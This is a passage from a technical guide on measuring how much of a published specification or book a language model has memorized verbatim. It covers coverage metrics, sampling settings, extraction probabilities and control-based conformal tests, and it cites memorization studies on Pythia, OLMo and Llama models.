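The union means that each character counts once, however many matching suffixes contain it.

These rates can differ widely. Suppose a 1,000-character document has five clauses, of 400, 300, 100, 100 and 100 characters. The model can reproduce any part of the last 300 characters when given the text just before it, but no other part of the document. The tester gives the model the first half of each clause and asks for the second half. The three short clauses pass, so the share of clauses is 60%, but those clauses contain only 30% of the characters.

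Now the tester divides the same document into five windows of 200 characters, each with a 100-character prefix and a 100-character suffix. The suffixes of the last two windows lie in the memorized part, so the share of matching windows is 40%. Those two suffixes contain 200 of the document's 1,000 characters, so the coverage is 20%.

| Method | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clauses | 3 of 5 | 60% |
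| Share of separate windows | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Coverage by separate windows | 200 of 1,000 characters | 20% |
| Share of windows started every 50 characters | 5 of 17 | 29% |
| Coverage by windows started every 50 characters | 300 of 1,000 characters | 30% |

All five figures are correct, and they describe the same model. The share of clauses is high because the model has memorized the short ones, and every clause counts equally, whatever its length. Coverage by separate windows couldn't exceed 50% here even if a model had memorized everything, but the overlapping windows recover the full 300 characters.

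Adding windows biases coverage upward, because a character counts as covered if any suffix containing it succeeds, even if others fail. Coverage figures are comparable only if the testers used the same window length and spacing. If the matching rule accepts near-verbatim suffixes, coverage also includes the few characters the model got wrong, unless the tester subtracts them.

The share of clauses that pass is the natural measure of how many of a specification's rules the model can recite, but coverage is a better measure of how much of the text it has memorized. It helps to report both, along with the lengths of the clauses that passed.

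An average rate can also hide a fully memorized part. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* started a window every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*, and counted a suffix as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large collection of books, but effectively all of *1984*. Most of the 200 books in the study had coverage below 2%. Memorization could be just as uneven within a specification if many web pages copy its introduction but nobody quotes the rest, so the rate is worth calculating for each section as well as for the whole document.

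### How uncertain the rate is

If the tester runs every clause once with a fixed prompt and the output doesn't vary, the match rate for that document is exact, with no sampling error. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a test of every window in a book a census and don't put confidence intervals on its results. The tester needs an interval when testing only some of the clauses or drawing conclusions about similar text that wasn't in the test.

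For a random sample of separate clauses, the Clopper-Pearson interval is a good choice. It comes directly from the binomial distribution, so it also works for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. Suppose $k$ of $n$ clauses pass. The lower limit $p_L$ and the upper limit $p_U$ of the 95% interval are the solutions of

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

and

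$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

The lower limit is the match rate at which $k$ or more matches would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would have that probability. If nothing matches, the lower limit is 0, and if everything matches, the upper limit is 1.

With 10 matches in 100 clauses, the interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. With 3 in 5, it runs from 15% to 95%, which is hardly informative. With no matches in 140, the upper limit is 2.6%.

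The formula assumes that the results are independent. Cooper and colleagues could use it for their Wikipedia rates because they drew 5,000 passages independently and at random. Results from overlapping windows aren't independent, because the windows share most of their text.

In the imaginary document, with a window every 50 characters, 5 of 17 pass, and the Clopper-Pearson formula gives an interval from 10% to 56%. With a window every 10 characters, 21 of 81 pass, and the interval shrinks to between 17% and 37%. The narrower interval overstates how much more the tester has learned, because both results come from the same 300 memorized characters.

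Windows that don't overlap share no text, but their results are still not fully independent. People tend to quote a specification in whole paragraphs or sections, and a developer that writes training documents about one section at a time may expose the model to some sections more than others. Windows from the same section are therefore likely to pass or fail together.

A better method is to resample whole sections, which is called a cluster bootstrap. If the document has 30 sections, the tester draws 30 at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then calculates the match rate from all the windows in the drawn sections and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting rates. Each window should belong to the section that contains its suffix, and the simplest way to handle suffixes that cross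 a section boundary is to leave them out.

This works only if there are enough sections. Suppose the imaginary document has three: the 400-character clause, the 300-character clause, and the three short clauses together. In about 30% of the resamples, the memorized section doesn't appear, and the rate is 0%. In about 4%, only the memorized section is drawn, and the rate is 100%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0% to 100%. With so few sections, the tester can still report the rate for each one but has very little basis for generalizing beyond them.

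The same method can compare two models on one specification. The tester draws the same sections for both models each time and records the difference between their rates. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a section full of stock phrases tends to raise both rates and has less effect on the difference.

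## How sampling settings change the measured rate

Most chat products choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a perfect recitation on one run and a paraphrase on the next. The match rate therefore depends on the rule for choosing tokens and on how many attempts the tester allows.

### Greedy decoding, temperature, top-k and top-p

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. In theory this makes the output fixed, so the tester needs only one run per clause. Most published memorization rates come from this method.

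The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Three settings can change those probabilities before the draw. The temperature $T$ sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favor the tokens that were already likely, and as $T$ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance.

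Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With $k = 1$, it is the same as greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, such as 0.9. The size of that set depends on how spread out the probabilities are, and might range from one token to hundreds.

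Both cutoffs can raise or lower a suffix's generation probability. If the cutoff keeps every token of the suffix, the suffix becomes more likely, because the probability of the removed tokens is redistributed among those that remain. If the cutoff removes even one token of the suffix, the generation probability is zero, and the model will never produce the suffix under that setting, however many samples the tester takes.

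### Two worked examples

Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the correct token at every step, so it always reproduces the suffix. One sample at temperature 1 reproduces it with a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

At temperature 0.5, the exponent $1/T$ is 2, so the formula squares both probabilities. They become 0.81 and 0.01, and rescaling gives the correct token a probability of $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.988. The probability of matching all 50 tokens is then $0.988^{50}$, or about 54%. Halving the temperature makes a match about 100 times as likely.

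Greedy decoding can also fail on text that the model has memorized almost perfectly. The PDF of Anthropic's constitution has "all our other guidance" where the web page has "all of our other guidance". Suppose a model was trained on both copies. After "all", it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "of", 0.45 to "our" and 0.05 to some third word. It assigns a probability of 1 to every other token in the PDF's version of the suffix. If the tester uses the PDF, greedy decoding never matches, because it always picks "of". One sample at temperature 1 matches 45% of the time, and at least one of six samples matches with a probability of $1 - 0.55^6$, or about 97%.

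The table shows the probability that a single output matches in each example.

| Setting | 50 tokens at 0.9 each | One token at 0.45 against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 54% | 44.5% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.5% | 45% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.00006% | 41.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 2 | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.8 | 100% | 47.4% |

Temperature has a large effect in the first example because a small change in each probability compounds over 50 tokens. In the second, only one token is in doubt, so temperature makes little difference until it gets close to 0. A top-p of 0.8 removes the alternative in the first example and makes the match certain, but in the second it removes only the third word.

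Greedy decoding can miss a memorized passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of the suffix right, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so it took a different token and diverged from the text. If it had taken the correct token, it would have reproduced the rest of the suffix. Top-k sampling with $k = 40$ produces this suffix 16.2% of the time.

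In another of their examples, a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player, greedy decoding put him in the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 ones and got the rest of the 50 tokens right except for a second mention of the year. The correct version came up in 9.1% of samples.

### How many samples to allow

Hayes and colleagues turned the idea of repeated attempts into a definition. Let $q$ be the suffix's generation probability under the chosen settings. One sample misses with probability $1 - q$, and $n$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. The suffix is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if it appears at least once in $n$ samples with a probability of at least $p$:

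$$1 - (1 - q)^n \ge p.$$

Here $p$ is a probability that the tester chooses, and has nothing to do with the prefix or with top-p. To find the number of samples, rearrange this to $(1-q)^n \le 1-p$ and take logarithms. Because $\log(1-q)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

For $q = 0.01$ and $p = 0.95$, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 samples. At the same $p$, the tester needs 29 samples for a suffix with $q = 0.1$ and 2,995 for one with $q = 0.001$. For the Pythia passage with $q = 0.162$, the first match takes about six samples on average, but the tester needs 17 to be 95% sure of getting one.

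The formula also shows how easily a tester can inflate a match rate by drawing more samples. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing each clause of a specification in any one sample, and a clause passes if at least one sample matches. The expected pass rate is 1% with one sample per clause, 18% with 20, and 95% with 299, although the model is the same in each case. A statement that the model "can reproduce 95% of the specification" would be true in a sense, but it would mean little without the number of samples.

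Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values for $n$ and $p$, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A leaked credit card number can do harm even if it took a thousand attempts to extract. A specification is public, so the tester is looking for evidence of memorization. A clause that appears once in a thousand samples is much weaker evidence than one that appears in half of them. It makes sense to choose $n$ before the test and to also report the share of all outputs that match, which doesn't grow with $n$.

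### How much greedy decoding misses

Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling at $k = 40$ and temperature 1. They tested both on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in Pythia's training data, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Maximum with top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

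Greedy decoding found between a seventh and a fifth of what unlimited sampling could find. But the maximum counts every suffix that can appear under the top-k cutoff, however rarely. Without the cutoff, every suffix would have some tiny chance of appearing, and the maximum would be 100%. The 9.04% and 16.07% therefore depend partly on the cutoff and don't measure the share of emails that the models had memorized.

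With few samples, greedy decoding can find more suffixes than sampling does. If a suffix counts only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing in the samples, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 samples per email for the sampled rate to match the greedy rate. At a required probability of 99.9%, it needs more than 169. This happens because a suffix that greedy decoding reproduces every time may appear in only one of 200 random samples, as in the first worked example.

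Greedy decoding and sampling can rank models differently by how much they have memorized. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. With sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of samples tested. A comparison of two developers' models on the same specification could have the same problem, so it is worth checking the ranking under both methods.

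No simple rule predicts which sampling settings find the most text. With one sample and a required probability of 10%, Hayes and colleagues found about 1.5% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B with $k = 2$, but less than the greedy rate of 1.3% with $k = 40$ or $k = 80$. With more samples, the larger values of $k$ found more than $k = 2$ did. A larger $k$ spreads the probability over more tokens, which lowers the rate when there are few samples, but it also allows suffixes that a smaller $k$ makes impossible. Hayes and colleagues saw similar patterns with top-p and temperature.

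Later work also found that greedy decoding misses memorized text. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Pythia 12B and Enron emails, and greedy decoding reproduced 4.5% of the suffixes exactly. With top-k sampling, 6.8% of the suffixes had a generation probability above 1%, but only 1.4% had one above 50%. Sampling can therefore seem to find more or less memorized text than greedy decoding, depending on the threshold.

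Cooper and colleagues separated the effects of the decoding method and the matching rule in tests of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. For sampling, they counted a passage if its probability under top-k with $k = 40$ was at least 0.1%.

| Method | Exact suffix | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Accepting a few edits recovers much of the memorized text that greedy decoding misses, probably because many of the misses are small slips, such as the one involving the handball player's Olympics. Greedy decoding with a near-verbatim rule is a reasonable choice for a tester who can generate only one output per clause.

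### Computing the probability or estimating it

A tester who has the model's weights can compute $q$ without generating any text. The tester runs the prefix and the true suffix through the model together, applies the temperature and any cutoff to the probabilities at each position, and multiplies the resulting probabilities of the true suffix tokens. In practice, programs add logarithms instead, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for the computer to store.

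Calculating the probability that a model will complete a prefix with the exact suffix takes a single pass, because the passage is already known and the model doesn't have to generate it token by token. The same pass also gives the probabilities for other temperatures and cutoffs, and for any other split of the passage into prefix and suffix. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated probabilities.

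Exact scoring needs the probabilities of a text that the tester supplies. Without them, the tester has to estimate $q$ by sampling. If $m$ of $n$ outputs match, the estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{with standard error} \quad \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

Estimating a small probability takes many more samples than getting a first match. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of $q$, the tester needs about 100 samples if $q$ is 0.5, 9,900 if it is 0.01, and 100,000 if it is 0.001. Even if no samples match, $q$ may be well above zero. The upper limit of its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is then 17% with 20 samples and 3.6% with 100.

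A specification test seldom needs a precise estimate for each clause. Drawing 20 samples for each of 140 clauses gives 2,800 outputs, and the share that match is a fairly good estimate of the average generation probability over the document. The 20 samples for one clause only show roughly whether the model produces it often, sometimes or rarely. By contrast, drawing 299 samples for each of 279 windows would take more than 83,000 requests.

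The samples also have to be independent. Each needs a new conversation, and the service must not return a stored reply to a repeated prompt.

### Beam search for near-verbatim text

Exact scoring works for one exact suffix. The probability that the model produces either the suffix or a close variant is much harder to compute, because it is a sum over every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants within two substitutions. Cooper and colleagues get around this with decoding-constrained beam search, which looks only at the most probable continuations. In their main experiments it worked as follows:

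1. The model processes the prefix and computes the probabilities of the first suffix token under top-k sampling with $k = 40$. The search keeps the 20 most probable tokens as the starts of 20 continuations.
2. It extends each continuation by each of the 40 tokens that top-k allows next. This gives 800 candidates, and the probability of each is the product of its token probabilities so far.
3. It keeps the 20 most probable candidates and repeats the previous step until it reaches the last token.
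4. At the last token, it keeps all 800 candidates, discards those that differ from the true suffix by more than five token edits, and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

The sum is a lower bound on the true probability. Every variant in it is a possible output with an exactly known probability, but the search may have dropped others.

A search that keeps the 20 most probable continuations at each step works well for memorized text because such text rarely strays from the model's top choices. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.1%, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 0.87. At most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, so at least 41 must be the model's first choice. Such a continuation will usually stay among the best 20. The search always keeps a continuation whose total probability stays above 1/21, or about 4.8%,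 through the last token, because at most 20 continuations of the same length can be that probable.

Counting only exact matches can greatly understate how often a model reproduces a passage. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3%, while the exact suffix and the close variants that the search found have a combined probability of 71.6%. In tests of Llama 2 70B on the same book, 1,606 passages met the 0.1% threshold only when close variants were included. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero under the top-k setting. A typical difference was a space next to a dash. Specifications that circulate as PDFs, web pages and source files are likely to produce the same kind of variation.

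The table compares how much compute each method needs for one passage with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. A token evaluation means that the model processes one token once.

| Method | Token evaluations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99 | One continuation |
| Exact scoring | 100 | Probability of the exact suffix |
| Beam search | 1,030 | Lower bound for the suffix and its close variants |
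| 3,000 samples | 147,050 | 95% chance of at least one match if the probability is 0.1% |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 | Estimate of a 0.1% probability with a standard error of 10% |

Beam search takes about ten times as much compute as greedy decoding but far less than sampling. For one *Gatsby* passage, it used about as much compute as 20 samples, and its lower bound was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues also describe a version that drops a continuation as soon as it can no longer finish within five edits of the suffix. This lets the search keep more useful candidates and stop early if none remain. Both versions need the model's token probabilities at every step, so they are practical mainly for models with public weights.

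### What an outsider can set

With public weights, the tester controls everything described so far. With a commercial API, the provider decides which settings are available, and this can differ between models and change over time. The tester should check the current documentation for the exact model and answer three questions:

- Can the request set the temperature, and does the model accept 0? Some models may allow only the default.
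- Are top-k and top-p available, and what are their defaults? If the API applies a cutoff that the tester can't turn off, some suffixes may be impossible to produce.
- Does the API return token probabilities? If so, do they cover the text in the prompt or only the text the model generates, and how many alternatives does it list at each position?

An API that lists only the most probable next tokens may still allow exact scoring. The tester sends the prefix, reads the probability of the first suffix token, appends that token and sends the longer text, repeating this for each suffix token. A 50-token suffix takes 50 requests, and on a chat model the method works only if the API lets the tester prefill the answer. If the correct token isn't listed, the tester knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. The tester must also check whether the listed probabilities already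 reflect the temperature setting.

Models that reason before they answer make exact scoring harder still. The probability of the suffix then depends on the reasoning text $r$, which varies from run to run:

$$P(x \mid p) = \sum_r P(r \mid p)\, P(x \mid p, r).$$

As before, $p$ is the prefix and $x$ is the suffix. We can't sum over every possible line of reasoning $r$, but repeated sampling makes this unnecessary because each run draws a new $r$ and then an answer.

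If the settings are fixed or hidden, the tester can still run every passage several times and report the rate under the product's default settings. That rate reflects what the product's users would get, but it isn't directly comparable with a rate from greedy decoding or from another product, since the defaults may differ.

### Why temperature 0 can still vary

The temperature formula divides by $T$, so it is undefined at 0, and software normally uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0. The same prompt should then always give the same output, but commercial systems can still return different outputs.

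One possible cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server that processes many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is.

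The resulting differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But once the model picks a different token, everything after it can change. A clause that the model has memorized well should be fairly stable, because the correct token is usually much more probable than any other at every position. A clause where two tokens are nearly tied, for example where two versions of a specification differ, may pass on one run and fail on the next.

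Larger differences can also occur because the provider updated the model without renaming it, changed a hidden system prompt or sent the request to a different version of the model. Fixing the random seed, where the API allows it, makes random draws repeatable but doesn't prevent these changes.

The simplest precaution is to run each clause a few times at temperature 0 and count how many clauses give different outputs across runs. If none do, one run per clause is probably enough. If many do, the tester should treat the test as a sampling test and estimate a match probability for each clause instead of recording a single pass or fail.

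### Settings to report with a match rate

The two greedy rates for Pythia 12B on Enron emails were 3.07% and 4.5%, although both tests used the same model, suffix length and decoding method. Melis and colleagues point out that the earlier paper doesn't fully describe how it filtered and sampled the emails, so their own choices may not match it. A difference of this size could easily pass for a difference between two models. To make a result interpretable, a report on a specification test should include at least:

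- the exact model name and version, the dates of the runs, and whether the tester used the weights, an API or a chat product
- the version and format of the specification, any cleaning of the text, and the rule for choosing passages
- the full prompt, including any system prompt, and the lengths of the prefix and suffix in tokens, with the name of the tokenizer
- the temperature, top-k and top-p, with a note on any that were fixed or unknown
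- the reasoning setting, the limit on output length and the random seed, where these apply
- the number of samples per passage, and whether a passage passes on one match, on a share of matches or on a calculated probability
- the matching rule and its tolerance
- the number of refusals, blocked answers and failed requests, and whether the tester retried them
- the share of passages whose output changed between identical runs at temperature 0

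## Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

Listing all of those settings doesn't show whether the model memorized the text or guessed it. Suppose a model correctly completes 8% of a specification's clauses, with a ten-token suffix each time. On the same test, it completes 2% of clauses written after its training ended. It can't have memorized those, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the original rate.

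Cooper and colleagues formalize this comparison by calling the passages under test candidates and comparable passages from outside the training data controls. A candidate's high generation probability counts as evidence of memorization only if it is higher than the controls' probabilities. Many earlier studies ran no such comparison, or ran one that didn't fit their claims. For example, one study proposed testing for memorization by searching for a prompt shorter than the text it produces. Its controls were random tokens and recent news sentences, but its claims were about famous quotations, which may be much easier to guess. Its main results also came from different models than the control results did.

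A control must also be new under the matching rule. If the rule allows five token edits, no passage in the training data may be within five edits of the control. A sentence that differs from a training sentence by one comma is therefore not a valid control.

### The conformal test

The conformal test is a statistical method that judges a candidate by its rank among the controls. It has five steps:

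1. Choose the candidates, and select $N$ controls by the same rule. They should match the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that affects how easy a passage is to guess.
2. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding settings and the score. The score can be the generation probability, or simply 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the highest acceptable false-positive rate, before seeing any scores.
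4. Score the controls and sort them from highest to lowest. The threshold is the score in position $K = \lfloor \alpha(N+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
5. Score each candidate in the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

The same rule can be written as a p-value. For a candidate $s$ and controls $W_1, \dots, W_N$,

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \left|\{i : \mathrm{score}(W_i) \ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}\right|}{N+1}.$$

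The numerator counts the candidate itself and every control that scores at least as high. The candidate counts as memorized if $\hat p(s) \le \alpha$. This rule is equivalent to step 5, because a candidate scores higher than the control in position $K$ exactly when fewer than $K$ controls score at least as high as the candidate.

To see why this limits false positives, suppose the candidate was not in the training data and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $N+1$ scores, so it lands in the top $K$ with probability $K/(N+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make false claims rarer. The scores can follow any distribution as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would stay the same if someone shuffled the candidate and the controls.

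With $N$ controls, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(N+1)$, because the count always includes the candidate itself. A test at the 1% level therefore needs at least 99 controls, and a test at the 0.1% level needs at least 999. With fewer, the test can't identify any candidate as memorized, however high its score.

The guarantee holds on average over the control samples the tester might have drawn, so the threshold set from one sample can give a false-positive rate above the target. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate is above the target for 44% of possible control samples, although it is at most 0.18% for 95% of them.

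A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized, since a different prompt or score might have revealed it. The test needs no special rule against prompts that contain the answer, such as "repeat after me", because copying raises the controls' scores just as much, which raises the threshold.

### Wikipedia articles from before and after the cutoff

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 candidates from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. Every passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens.

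With greedy decoding, a passage either matches or doesn't, so there is only one possible threshold. If the model reproduces $m$ of the $N$ controls, the lowest possible false-positive rate is $(m+1)/(N+1)$.

| Suffix length | Candidates reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the candidate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

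A researcher who tested only the candidates would attribute the whole 7.54% to memorization. The comparison can't identify which matches are guesses, but it shows that a ten-token match is weak evidence on its own. The 0.04% floor for 50 tokens is too high, because it comes from a single control that the model reproduced, and that control turned out to contain older text.

Shorter suffixes are even worse. With a suffix of one token, the model got 65% of the candidates right and 58% of the controls. The gap was widest at three tokens, about ten percentage points, but the model still got about 22% of the controls right at that length.

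Generation probabilities give a finer comparison. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold was 0.95 for ten-token suffixes and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. The model must therefore be almost certain to produce a ten-token suffix before it counts as memorized, while a 50-token suffix counts even if the model would produce it only about once in 110,000 samples.

To compare results at such different thresholds, Cooper and colleagues define the calibrated memorization rate. It is the share of candidates above the threshold minus the false-positive rate that the controls certify:

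$$\hat M = \hat G - \alpha_N, \qquad \alpha_N = \frac{K}{N+1}.$$

Here $\hat G$ is the share of candidates above the threshold. At the 0.1% level, the calibrated rate was 1.06% for ten-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. The longer suffixes produced far fewer matches but more evidence of memorization. If the controls are well matched, the calibrated rate is a lower bound on the share of candidates the model has memorized, because it leaves out memorized passages that score below the threshold.

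When several models are compared, each needs its own threshold, because a better model is also better at guessing unseen text. On the same passages, with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, the calibrated rates at the 0.1% level were 2.74% for OLMo 2 7B, 3.68% for the 13B model and 3.70% for the 32B model. Separate thresholds would also work for comparing two developers' models on one specification.

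Controls with a safe date can still contain old text. Twelve of the 5,000 controls did, although their articles were from 2024, and ten of those twelve were among the highest-scoring. Removing all twelve raised the calibrated rate at the strictest possible level from 0.44% to 3.06%, so contaminated controls hide memorization. If the controls are poorly matched and harder to guess than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test makes more false claims than its stated rate allows.

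### A census of a single book

Wikipedia is large enough for researchers to draw random samples from it. For a single document, Cooper and colleagues instead use a census, testing every window. They applied it to Llama 3.1 70B and four books from its training data, pairing each with a book by the same author published after the model's cutoff. The threshold is the highest probability of any suffix in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The table gives the coverage above that threshold, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes and top-k sampling with $k = 40$.

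| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | Effectively none |

The results for the first three books don't depend much on borderline passages. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000, coverage was still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%. *Killer Instinct* had only one window above its threshold, although it was also in the training data. A specification could give the same result, so a census that finds nothing doesn't show that the model never trained on the document.

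The census has no false-positive rate, because it doesn't sample from a population and its overlapping windows aren't exchangeable. Its threshold depends entirely on one control passage, so contamination is a bigger problem than in the Wikipedia test. A single well-known quotation in the later book could push the threshold close to 1. The researchers had Claude search the web for the sources of the highest-scoring control passages, and they removed a passage only after a person confirmed it came from an older text.

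A suffix can clear such a low threshold without ever appearing in practice. If its probability is $10^{-21}$, a 95% chance of producing it once takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ samples. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a new definition of extractable memorization, with two requirements:

- The candidate's score clears a threshold set by matched controls.
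- A fixed procedure reproduces the candidate within $n$ queries with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Nasr and colleagues' definition from 2023 had neither a control nor a limit on queries.

As an illustration, the 2026 paper sets $n$ to 100,000 and the required probability to 95%, so a suffix needs a probability of about 0.003% per sample. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractably memorized verbatim, and allowing up to five token edits raises this to 18.7%. The other 56% or so of the verbatim coverage is memorized, but random sampling is unlikely to produce it within the budget. With far less compute, beam search recovered exact text covering 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed.

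Anyone who tests a specification through a commercial API that doesn't provide token probabilities can find only the text that the model produces fairly often, which may be a small part of what it has memorized.

### Text that researchers removed from the training data

Both tests assume that a model can memorize only text from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) question how much completing a text proves about the model's training data. They trained models with the GPT-2 design, from roughly 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For each training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

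They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences. In a stricter version, the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and the share fell to about 1%.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated Liu and colleagues' finding in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained a small OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments, including this one, within the same training run. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences verbatim, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data. The models and data differed, so the 74.4% and the 40% aren't directly comparable.

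If models often complete text they never trained on, completing a specification is weak evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates. A model that learned a passage from a slightly different copy has still memorized it, so completing the passage is not a false positive. They add that the failure of one procedure doesn't invalidate claims based on a different procedure with proper controls.

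Liu and colleagues' own results support much of this reply. They searched the training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Under the strict filter, the remaining completions were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model producing unpredictable text without a source. Matched controls should account for the patterns, since a model could complete a new passage that counts in Roman numerals just as easily.

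The two papers therefore disagree more about what counts as training data than about what the models did. It is still unsettled how close a near-duplicate has to be. Liu and colleagues accepted neighbors up to an edit distance of 20, while Cooper and colleagues' near-verbatim tests allowed five token edits, so some of those neighbors might not count under the narrower rule. The suffixes were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual length, which makes them easier to guess. On balance, the objection is convincing against the claim that an exact copy must have been in the training data, but much weaker against the claim that the model learned the wording from some source.

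Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how indirect that source can be. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each, for example by replacing many tokens with random ones. After training on copies in which about half the tokens were random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original text verbatim. A search of the training data for long exact matches would have found none. When the copies contained only short intact chunks surrounded by random tokens, the models mostly failed to reproduce the original.

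Specifications have many near-duplicates, so a model could learn a clause without training on an exact copy of the published page. For a verbatim test, training on a near-duplicate counts as exposure to the wording.

### Finding controls for a specification

The most obvious controls are clauses that first appeared in a later version of the same document. For example, the tester could take candidates from OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025, and controls from text added in a later version. The model should have finished training before the later version was published. A pretraining cutoff before that date isn't enough, because the developer can still add the new wording during fine-tuning. There is also some risk that the model saw a clause in an internal policy before it became public.

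The main problem is text carried over from earlier versions. A section with a new heading can consist largely of old sentences, and a reworded rule may differ from the old one by only a few tokens. The tester should compare every control with all earlier versions and discard near-duplicates, using the same tolerance as the matching rule. This matters most when there are few controls. With 99 controls and a target of 1%, the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, so a single carried-over sentence that the model has memorized could raise it enough that the test misses almost all the memorized candidates.

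The control's prefix should also be new. If an old sentence leads into a new one, a model that memorized the old version will assign a high probability to the old continuation and an unusually low one to the new text. The threshold may then be too low.

Changes in vocabulary, such as from "the assistant" to "GPT", can also lower the threshold. A model used to the older wording may give "GPT" a low probability each time it appears, which makes older clauses look memorized by comparison. The tester can change "GPT" back to "the assistant" in the controls or use only passages that don't contain the name.

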